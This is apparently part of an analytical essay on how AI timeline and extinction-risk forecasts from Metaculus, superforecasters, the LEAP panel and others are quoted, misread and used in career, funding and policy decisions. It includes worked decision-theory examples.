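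Some members of the same communities criticize this reliance. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a trader who once ranked first on Manifold argues that forecasting became part of effective altruist culture because it is fun and feels productive. The trader estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on it, and sees little sign that any forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. The sum is a rough guess, but the criticism is fair, and the public evidence only partly rebuts it.

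### Career advice

The best-documented case is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good. In March 2025, it announced that it would focus on helping the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. The first support it listed for that view was the combined forecast on Metaculus. The others were Epoch AI's analysis of the limits to scaling, the views of company insiders, and a review of the arguments for and against AGI arriving soon. 80,000 Hours planned little or no further research into careers unrelated to AI, and it greatly raised its bar for new material on other subjects.

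It is less clear that the Metaculus number made a difference. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and many of its staff already considered AI the priority. The version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on its own website makes the same case without mentioning Metaculus. 80,000 Hours changed its strategy because it believed AGI might come soon, but it could probably have reached that belief without Metaculus.

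The decision also did not need a precise date. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave about a 50% chance of AGI by April 2030, and by late October that had fallen to about 33%. Both probabilities are high enough to call AGI by 2030 plausible, so the three-year shift in the median forecast was no reason for 80,000 Hours to change course.

But it is hard to say what would lead 80,000 Hours to change course. It had said only that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A reader called untanglerfish asked it to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if, for example, AI models had failed a stated test by 2030. An organisation that never names such a test can start a policy partly because of forecasts, but is unlikely to end it because of them.

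### Grantmakers

The clearest public example of a forecast influencing a decision is Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired the call, which cites the tournament. Participants had predicted that AI would reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those tests would do little to settle the argument about AI's effects. Both results were reasons to fund harder and more informative tests.

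This was a good use of an imperfect forecast, because the decision did not depend on getting the date right. Participants underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but the faster rise only made new tests more urgent. Still, the account comes from someone with an interest in showing influence, and Open Philanthropy might have made the same decision anyway.

Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, also uses forecasts internally. Its grantmakers often write down the probability that a grant they are responsible for will achieve some result, then check the outcome to improve their judgment.

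Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, which promoted forecasting elsewhere. On February 25, 2026, it added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, warning that it would support fewer projects than announced, and the fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund, so the closure is only weak evidence that it has lost faith in forecasting.

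### Questions that nobody needed answered

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere argues that forecasting is most valuable when someone commissions it to inform a particular choice. AI forecasting mostly hasn't worked that way, which he sees as one reason why so few forecasts have changed a decision. His examples come from the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy paid for, in which forecasters predicted how many papers on language processing researchers would post by 2030, what share of American output would come from software and information services, and how much performance a dollar would buy in a graphics chip. The answers may improve someone's general picture of AI, but it is hard to name anyone who would act differently if software's share came out a percentage point higher.

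He suggests asking instead whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, whether funders will renew their support for an organisation, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own AI safety grants. He concedes that these might be worse forecasting questions. Most of them need someone's opinion to settle the answer, whereas anyone can count papers. Organisers who want objective scores therefore have a reason to choose less important questions.

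Whether a forecast matters to a decision also depends on the probability at which the best choice changes. Suppose that preparing for AGI by 2032 costs $1 million and saves $4 million if AGI arrives by then. Preparing is worth the money whenever the chance is above 25%. A new forecast that raises the chance from 40% to 60% doesn't change the decision, but one that lowers it from 30% to 20% does. Few published AI forecasts include such a threshold, so readers can't tell which revisions should concern them.

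Sempere points out that forecasting research originally aimed to make American intelligence reports more useful, and officials used those reports to make decisions. He would like forecasters to study a subject in depth and write a report that includes predictions, but says they rarely do.

### Governments, companies and the press

The British government has an internal forecasting site called Cosmic Bazaar. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes it as an attempt to improve intelligence analysis, especially of distant events that are neglected during a current crisis. By the time of the article, some 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on the site since 2020. That averages only about eight each, though roughly 200 people took part regularly. Forecasters used only public information, and 30 to 40 questions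 were open at a time.

The government does not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the programme's forecasts have ever changed a decision. Arc Digital thought it was probably too early to judge the programme's impact. The questions Arc Digital describes are about geopolitical flashpoints, so the programme is poor evidence that British officials rely on long-range forecasts of AI.

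The American platform INFER, which Open Philanthropy funded, has asked about AI more directly, though mostly about short-term technical progress. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* found the publicly visible results of INFER and Metaculus underwhelming for the money, including their usefulness to important decision-makers. The commenter accepted that private influence might make up for this but was sceptical.

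The Forecasting Research Institute says it has private influence. Its chief executive reports that its work has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The institute has also advised senior American national security officials, but it can't publish most of the details. One reader replied that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without it. Another concern was that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the policies worse. The chief executive answered that the work informing these policies had mostly covered biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Even if the institute did change a policy, outsiders can't check whether the change was an improvement.

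The *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Bloomberg have also cited the institute's research, and many outlets now quote prediction markets directly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* credits markets with improving election coverage. In 2016, many outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning, and the commenter says they now publish more reasonable figures. Markets may have helped, but outlets may also have become more careful after the embarrassment of 2016. Election forecasts can be checked within months, while a newspaper that prints a date for AGI may not find out for decades whether it misled its readers.

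### Reading an AGI date as a date for human-level AI

A report on climate change and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, cited Metaculus forecasters as predicting that AI better than humans at all relevant tasks would be created in 2042. A reader asked how the author had got this from the question's resolution criteria. The author had assumed that this was what artificial general intelligence meant, agreed that the criteria did not say so, and asked whether to change the text.

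The criteria are a short list of tests, and a system could pass them all without being able to do most jobs. The date therefore didn't support the sentence, though the sentence might have been roughly right by accident. A later point in the exchange was that forecasters may pay less attention to the written criteria than to a question's "vibe". If most of them were really predicting human-level AI, 2042 was a fair summary of their views, but anyone who quotes the date that way needs evidence that they were.

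The author misread the question, but Metaculus made that easy by putting "general AI system" in the title of a question about four tests. Any forecasters who went by the title instead of the tests also made a mistake.

### Quoting a median without its range

A sceptic commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* contrasts the short timelines of company leaders with expert opinion, saying that the median expert gives only a 50% chance that AI will automate all human jobs by 2116. That date appears in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the survey also gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, and a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A reader who sees only 2116 would conclude that researchers think AGI is about a century away.

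Leaving out the range can also exaggerate a disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Hadshar also gives the 90% intervals, which run from 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and from 2029 to 2097 for the experts, an overlap of 62 years. Someone planning for 2040 could conclude from the medians that neither group expects advanced AI by then, although 2040 is inside both intervals.

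When someone quotes a single date from a forecast without its range, the forecasters are not to blame, because they supplied the range. Platforms and organisers share responsibility with the person quoting if they put one date in large type and the range somewhere less visible.

### Using a short record to support a long-range claim

The sceptic also appeals to superforecasters, whose name suggests a proven record on this kind of question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first white paper, explains how people earned the name. Most were in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical questions. Later research found that these superforecasters stayed accurate on geopolitical questions over several years.

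Hadshar shows how to report such forecasts fairly. She gives the superforecasters' dates but warns that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to long-range questions, or to events unlike those they have forecast before.

Groups with strong short-range records also disagree with each other about AI. Sempere notes that his own group, Samotsvety, expects more from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. In 2023 Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. A few months earlier, the superforecasters had given it a 25% chance by 2048. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a writer can cite forecasters with excellent records in support of either view.

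### Counting overlapping forecasts as separate evidence

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* is one of the more careful public uses of these numbers. It compares five groups and lists the weaknesses of each.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Weaknesses that 80,000 Hours lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Reasons to exaggerate; too optimistic in the past |
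| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 | Unusual interest in AI; unproven at long range |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 | Less knowledge of AI; forecasts made before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | Unusual interest in AI; unproven at long range |

The article also warns about flaws in Metaculus's definition of AGI. The evidence supports its modest conclusion that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, and that the forecasts are too unreliable to rule it in or out.

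Readers could still make too much of the article's observation that every group had shortened its estimates, because the five groups did not reach their estimates independently. All of them saw the same rapid progress in language models, and some had people or definitions in common. Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, later helped write the *AI 2027* forecasts, and the tournament used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. If the groups' errors had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the five together would be only about as informative as 1.5 independent groups. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero.

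The strategy announcement of March 2025 invited this mistake more directly, by listing Metaculus and three other supports as separate points. Metaculus users can read Epoch AI's analysis and hear what company insiders expect, so their forecast probably already reflects both. Someone who starts from the Metaculus number and then moves further because of the other items is counting some of the evidence twice. (80,000 Hours did not claim that the four were independent.)

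Even the careful review has slips that could mislead a hurried reader. Its text puts Metaculus's 25% date at 2029 as of February 2026, but its summary table still has the January 2025 figure of 2027. A caption also calls the Metaculus estimate a mean, while the text calls it a median.

### How a predicted vote became a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its announcement, the institute said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The average expert gave a slow scenario a 28% chance.

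The survey asked panelists to predict a vote, not to give either probability. Its question, quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025), was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes. Bouchard compares this with an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give him a 55% chance of winning. His chance might be 70% or 90%.

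titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the institute had confused three questions. The table gives the answers of one imaginary expert, adapted from titotal's example. She thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice with 90% probability if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She also expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 19% in the second.

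| Where the question appeared | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of the report | How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| Footnote | How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| The survey itself | What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 34% |

The second answer is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%, and the third is 0.23 × 0.86 + 0.77 × 0.19, or about 34%. The third also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards people for stating the average outcome. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 19%, because she thinks that outcome is more likely.

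Readers can't tell from the published figure how likely the experts thought rapid progress was without knowing how the experts expected the panel to vote. An expert with the same expectations about the votes who answered 23% would have thought rapid progress only about 6% likely. If she instead expected half the panel to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and nobody to choose it otherwise, the same answer would imply a probability of 46%. The figure in the first version of the report could therefore have been far too high or far too low.

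The correction took a few weeks. Bouchard first objected that the announcement left out the words "best matching", which mattered because panelists had to pick one of three scenarios even if none fitted well. One of the report's authors agreed to add them but defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that a panel's collective judgment can stand in for the truth when organisers need something to score forecasts against. Bouchard raised the problem with vote shares on November 20, and titotal took it up with the institute. By December 2 the institute had changed both the report and the announcement. The figure is unchanged, but the report now presents it as a vote share, saying the average expert thinks that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

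The institute asked such an awkward question because a direct one could never be scored, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Its research director, Karger, also objected that this was one question in a long report whose five main findings each had other support. titotal accepts both points but replies that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the announcement had cited this one twice. titotal suggests first asking for the expert's own probability, then adding questions about the panel's vote that organisers can score.

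Bouchard was less convincing about AI itself. Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress, including robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard put the chance of reaching that scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. Bouchard's evidence included Metaculus's median forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot. But if the chance were the same every year, that median would imply a chance of about 40% by the end of 2030. The scenario also required less than a reliable robot, since its robots could be slow and need occasional help. In the slow scenario, AI rarely found new solutions to difficult problems, but within a year AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

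### Who made the mistake

What else to distrust depends on whether the forecaster, the platform or the person quoting the forecast made the mistake. AI researchers misjudged AI's progress when they gave 2054 as their median for a Millennium Prize solution, and that is a reason to doubt their other forecasts about mathematics. The climate report attributed to Metaculus users a claim they never made, so its mistake is no reason to trust them less.

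In the LEAP case, people made mistakes at every stage. The organisers wrote a three-and-a-half-page question, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what they were asking. At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later said he had misread it, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. The report then described the answers as probabilities.

Rewording the report corrected the authors' mistake but not any confusion among the panelists. Some may have given their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted a vote, and nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer. The old wording also survived elsewhere. Below the Forecasting Research Institute's corrected announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, an automatically generated summary still described experts as giving rapid progress "only a 23% chance".

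## Whether these forecasts should guide long-term decisions

Even a correctly quoted forecast may be a poor basis for a decision. The sharpest dispute is over estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because people use them to argue for costly laws. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates are misleading and useless for public policy, though they don't object to researchers or companies using them.

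### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to ban the open release of AI models therefore has to explain how it arrived at its probability of disaster, and they see only three ways to do that.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Another is to use a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, know how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and can calculate how large one would have to be to ruin farming worldwide, so they can estimate the risk of an impact that nobody has seen. There is no comparable theory for estimating the risk of losing control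 of an AI.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, but a good record on other questions may not be enough reason to trust it. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe her. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a review of ways to estimate extinction risks, quotes Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions can't be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once", so nobody can build a record on extinction itself.

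Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster could do well on ordinary questions while greatly exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to reliably get the better Brier score.

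This objection is weaker than it seems from the figure of a trillion. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and a test made up only of long shots could be far shorter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that, so she has probably been overstating the risks. Organisers could therefore detect a general habit of overstating rare risks. They still couldn't show that skill at forecasting floods and coups carries over to extinction by AI, and the alien example remains a good argument on that point.

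They also wrote that anyone who did use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters had beaten specialists in earlier research. But the first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later showed that superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts, which removed the main reason for that preference.

The principle about freedom can also support the other side. A government that lets companies build a dangerous technology exposes people to a risk they could reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor only promise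 to argue for the claim later.

### The case for stating a number anyway

Forecasters reply that decisions imply probabilities even if nobody writes them down. If a safety law would be worth passing if the risk were 1%, a minister who rejects it because the risk is "negligible" is assuming the risk is below 1%. Stating the probability lets other people examine that assumption.

Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day at 1%, and says such an attack would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand. By the same arithmetic that limited the sceptics about AI risk, her estimate could rise no higher than one in 10,000. If she had said only that she would become "much more worried", nobody could have found the mistake. But finding it doesn't tell her whether the risk of extinction is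 above or below 1%, which is all she needs to know.

Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events more broadly in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that words can hide large differences in likelihood. People would call it "very unlikely" that humans will reach Pluto by 2050, and would say the same of reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which is far less likely. Some people say we know too little about AI to give a number. He answers that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. If you know a coin is biased but not which way, the probability of heads is 50%, the same as for a fair coin.

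Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that probabilities for unique events make sense in principle. They object that these particular estimates have too little support to justify a policy.

The coins also show why the amount of knowledge can matter. They are equivalent for a single bet, but if you could watch one toss first, you would know how the coin that always lands the same way up will land next, whereas you would learn nothing about the fair coin's next toss. Governments can often choose between acting now and waiting to learn more, so two risks with the same probability may call for different policies.

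Numbers don't remove every misunderstanding, either, because people can understand a figure and still disagree about whether it is low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

Alexander also compares citing Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of an AI catastrophe to citing climatologists' belief in global warming. In both cases, he says, the expert's belief points to arguments that other people can read. That is fair, but the arguments about AI catastrophe, unlike the climatologists' arguments, don't include theories that have passed many tests.

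### Why the estimates are so far apart

In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that such guesses have no natural limits. Someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population can still rule out 20 billion or a few hundred, but a small probability can always be smaller.

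Good data may not help much with long-range forecasts. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and larger attacks become rarer in a regular way. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern holds over only three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in death toll, and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight departure from the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. Forecasts of deaths caused by AI have no such pattern to extrapolate from.

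Modesty can also produce large errors. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption within 50 years, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's estimate is about 700 times too high.

But uncertainty can also justify a higher estimate. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5% should say about 2.5%, the average of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle of her range might better reflect what she believes, but the average is the right figure for a government comparing expected losses.

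titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, describes a further problem, known as the optimizer's curse. If you estimate many risks with large errors and then pick the highest, you will probably pick one that you overestimated. titotal simulated a researcher ranking 100 threats, with estimates typically off by two orders of magnitude in either direction. The top threat typically looked about 60,000 times as likely to cause extinction as it really was.

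The general warning is sound, but the size of the overestimate depends on that guess about the errors. If the errors are typically one order of magnitude, the same model gives an overestimate of only about a hundredfold. titotal also assumed that serious threats are very rare. Under those settings, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%, so almost any estimate of 1% must be wrong. titotal acknowledges that no data on human extinction exist to test these assumptions.

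### When accuracy matters

A planner can sometimes decide without knowing whose forecast is right. Suppose a disaster that would cost 50 units has a chance p of happening, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure saves 25p units on average, so it is worth buying whenever its price is below 25p. The table uses the tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts.

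| Price of the measure | Worth buying if the chance is above | Average gain if the chance is 0.38% | Average gain if the chance is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4% | −0.905 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 units | 2% | −0.405 | +0.25 |
| 0.05 units | 0.2% | +0.045 | +0.70 |

Both groups should reject the measure at a price of 1 unit and buy it at 0.05. They disagree only at 0.5. A planner who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right would reject it at 0.5, because its average value is 0.42 units. Finding out which group is right before deciding would be worth 0.125 units, a quarter of the price. At the other two prices, finding out would be worth nothing, because it would not change her decision.

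The measure's effect and the size of the loss are also uncertain. If the measure cuts the risk by a tenth instead of half, all the thresholds become five times as high, and the superforecasters should reject even the cheapest version. Someone who counts every person who might ever live could put the loss at 50,000 units instead of 50. The 1-unit measure would then be worth buying at any probability above 0.004%, so both groups should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely he is to exist.

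### Policies that hold up across forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. That November, they and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a list of shared views, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides supported independent audits and public reporting by AI companies and thought that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

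One of their shared forecasts was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem ten months after they made it. Independent audits are just as useful despite that mistake. The main attraction of policies like these is that their value doesn't depend on such forecasts being right.

The biggest choices may have no option that works well whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that freely available models would help people defend themselves if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote these models cautiously and be ready to change course, which makes sense only if their view of AI is probably right. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will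 start improving itself within two to ten years.

Governments also have to carry out the policies that everyone supports. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say they have yet to see concrete action from the US federal government on audits or transparency. They think one reason is that making society more resilient takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

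A planner can also look for robustness by limiting her worst mistake instead of choosing one probability, but the result still depends on whose estimates she considers. Buying the 0.5-unit measure wastes 0.405 units if the superforecasters are right, and rejecting it gives up 0.25 if the experts are right, so on those two estimates she should reject it. Now suppose she also considers the 20% estimate from the people most concerned about AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who were forecasting a slightly broader catastrophe. If they are right, rejecting the measure gives up 4.5 units, so she should buy it.

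### Commitments tied to events

A government can decide now what it will do if a particular event occurs, without having to agree on when it will happen. Companies then know what to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan have in effect named an event that should change their minds. They say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since started a research organisation that will, among other things, test whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of such self-improvement.

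The trigger may come too late. Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass and enforce a law after the warning. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold. The government therefore has to set the trigger far below the level that worries it, which makes a false alarm more likely. Choosing the trigger level thus requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

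When a law takes effect only once AI reaches a set level on some test, the choice of test matters as much as the level. In the first results from Kapoor and colleagues' project, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. A law that takes effect when AI can write acceptable papers would therefore not yet be in force, while one that takes effect when the speed of progress doubles might already be, given METR's estimate for Anthropic. If companies keep the relevant results secret, the government may not learn that a law's condition has been met.

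### Keeping options open

It can be worth paying to delay a decision when waiting will bring better information. Suppose the planner who can't choose between 0.38% and 3% will learn which is right in a few years, when the measure will cost 0.6 units instead of 0.5. On average, she loses about 0.08 units if she buys now, but gains about 0.08 if she waits and buys only if the answer is 3%.

But if a fifth of the danger comes before she learns the answer, the later purchase saves only 0.6 units, exactly its price, so she gains nothing by waiting. Some choices also can't be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't recall the copies.

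People also disagree about which policy keeps more options open. Rodriguez and Cox present *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent working on safety, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting who can build powerful AI would concentrate control in a few companies and leave society badly exposed if the restrictions failed. A slowdown would give people time to correct mistakes about AI, but the powers used to enforce it might be hard to take back.

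### Planning for an early date

A planner can also prepare for the date by which an event has a 10% chance of happening, rather than the date by which it has a 50% chance. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If preparations take five years, a planner using the 50% date could wait until 2042 to start, while one using the 10% date would have needed to start in 2022, before the survey came out.

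The best date depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let E be the cost of each year of being ready too early and L the cost of each year of being late. The planner should be ready by the date when the chance that the event has already happened reaches

E / (E + L).

If the two costs are equal, this is 50%, the median. If being late is nine times as costly, it is 10%.

The early end of a forecast can be its least reliable part, as it was in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Planning for an early date can also mean preparing for an emergency indefinitely. If AGI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, the date by which it has a 10% chance of arriving is always about a year and a half away. Someone who keeps preparing for that date may never start a project that takes ten years to produce results.

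### Why a conditional forecast does not show what a policy would cause

To compare policies, planners often ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if a law passes and if it doesn't. The difference between the two forecasts does not measure the law's effect. Alexander's example is a forecaster asked in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps them win and then continues, even if their victory does no harm.

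The same problem can make a good AI law look harmful. In this invented example, the law halves the risk whether AI turns out to be dangerous or manageable, but politicians are much more likely to pass it if AI looks dangerous.

| Kind of AI | Chance of this kind | Chance the law passes | Catastrophe with the law | Catastrophe without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
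| Manageable | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

A perfect forecaster would give a 6.8% chance of catastrophe if the law passes and 2% if it doesn't, because the law's passage is a sign that AI is dangerous. Yet passing the law in every case would cut the overall risk from 4.8% to 2.4%.

The same problem may have affected the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, in which each side's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was the same whether or not governments required tests before release. Participants may have thought that testing was useless, or that it would help but governments would require it only if AI looked more dangerous, and the medians fit both explanations.

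Prediction markets have the same flaw. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight considers two markets on Tesla's share price, one that counts only if the board fires Elon Musk and one that counts only if it keeps him. Traders might expect a lower price if the board fires him because the firing would suggest that the board's chair hates him and may do other things to hurt the company. The price in the first market could therefore be lower even if a new chief executive would do a better job.

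Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using such markets to make decisions, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that making some decisions at random solves the problem. If a lottery decides whether a law passes, no one can infer from its passage how dangerous AI is. A regulator could use a lottery to choose which companies to audit first, but no government is likely to decide on an AI treaty that way. Alexander suggests asking AI forecasters about many combinations of background conditions to compare cases that differ only in the policy, but this works only if the combinations include the conditions that matter.

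The headline estimates of extinction risk have a related problem, because they already include each forecaster's guess about the precautions people will take. A comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates this with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but giving up on deflection for that reason would bring the danger back. Astronomers can instead estimate the risk if nobody acts. It is hard to say what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, since companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A planner who puts 0.38% or 3% into the earlier calculation may therefore be counting the benefit of a safety measure that the forecasters already expected.
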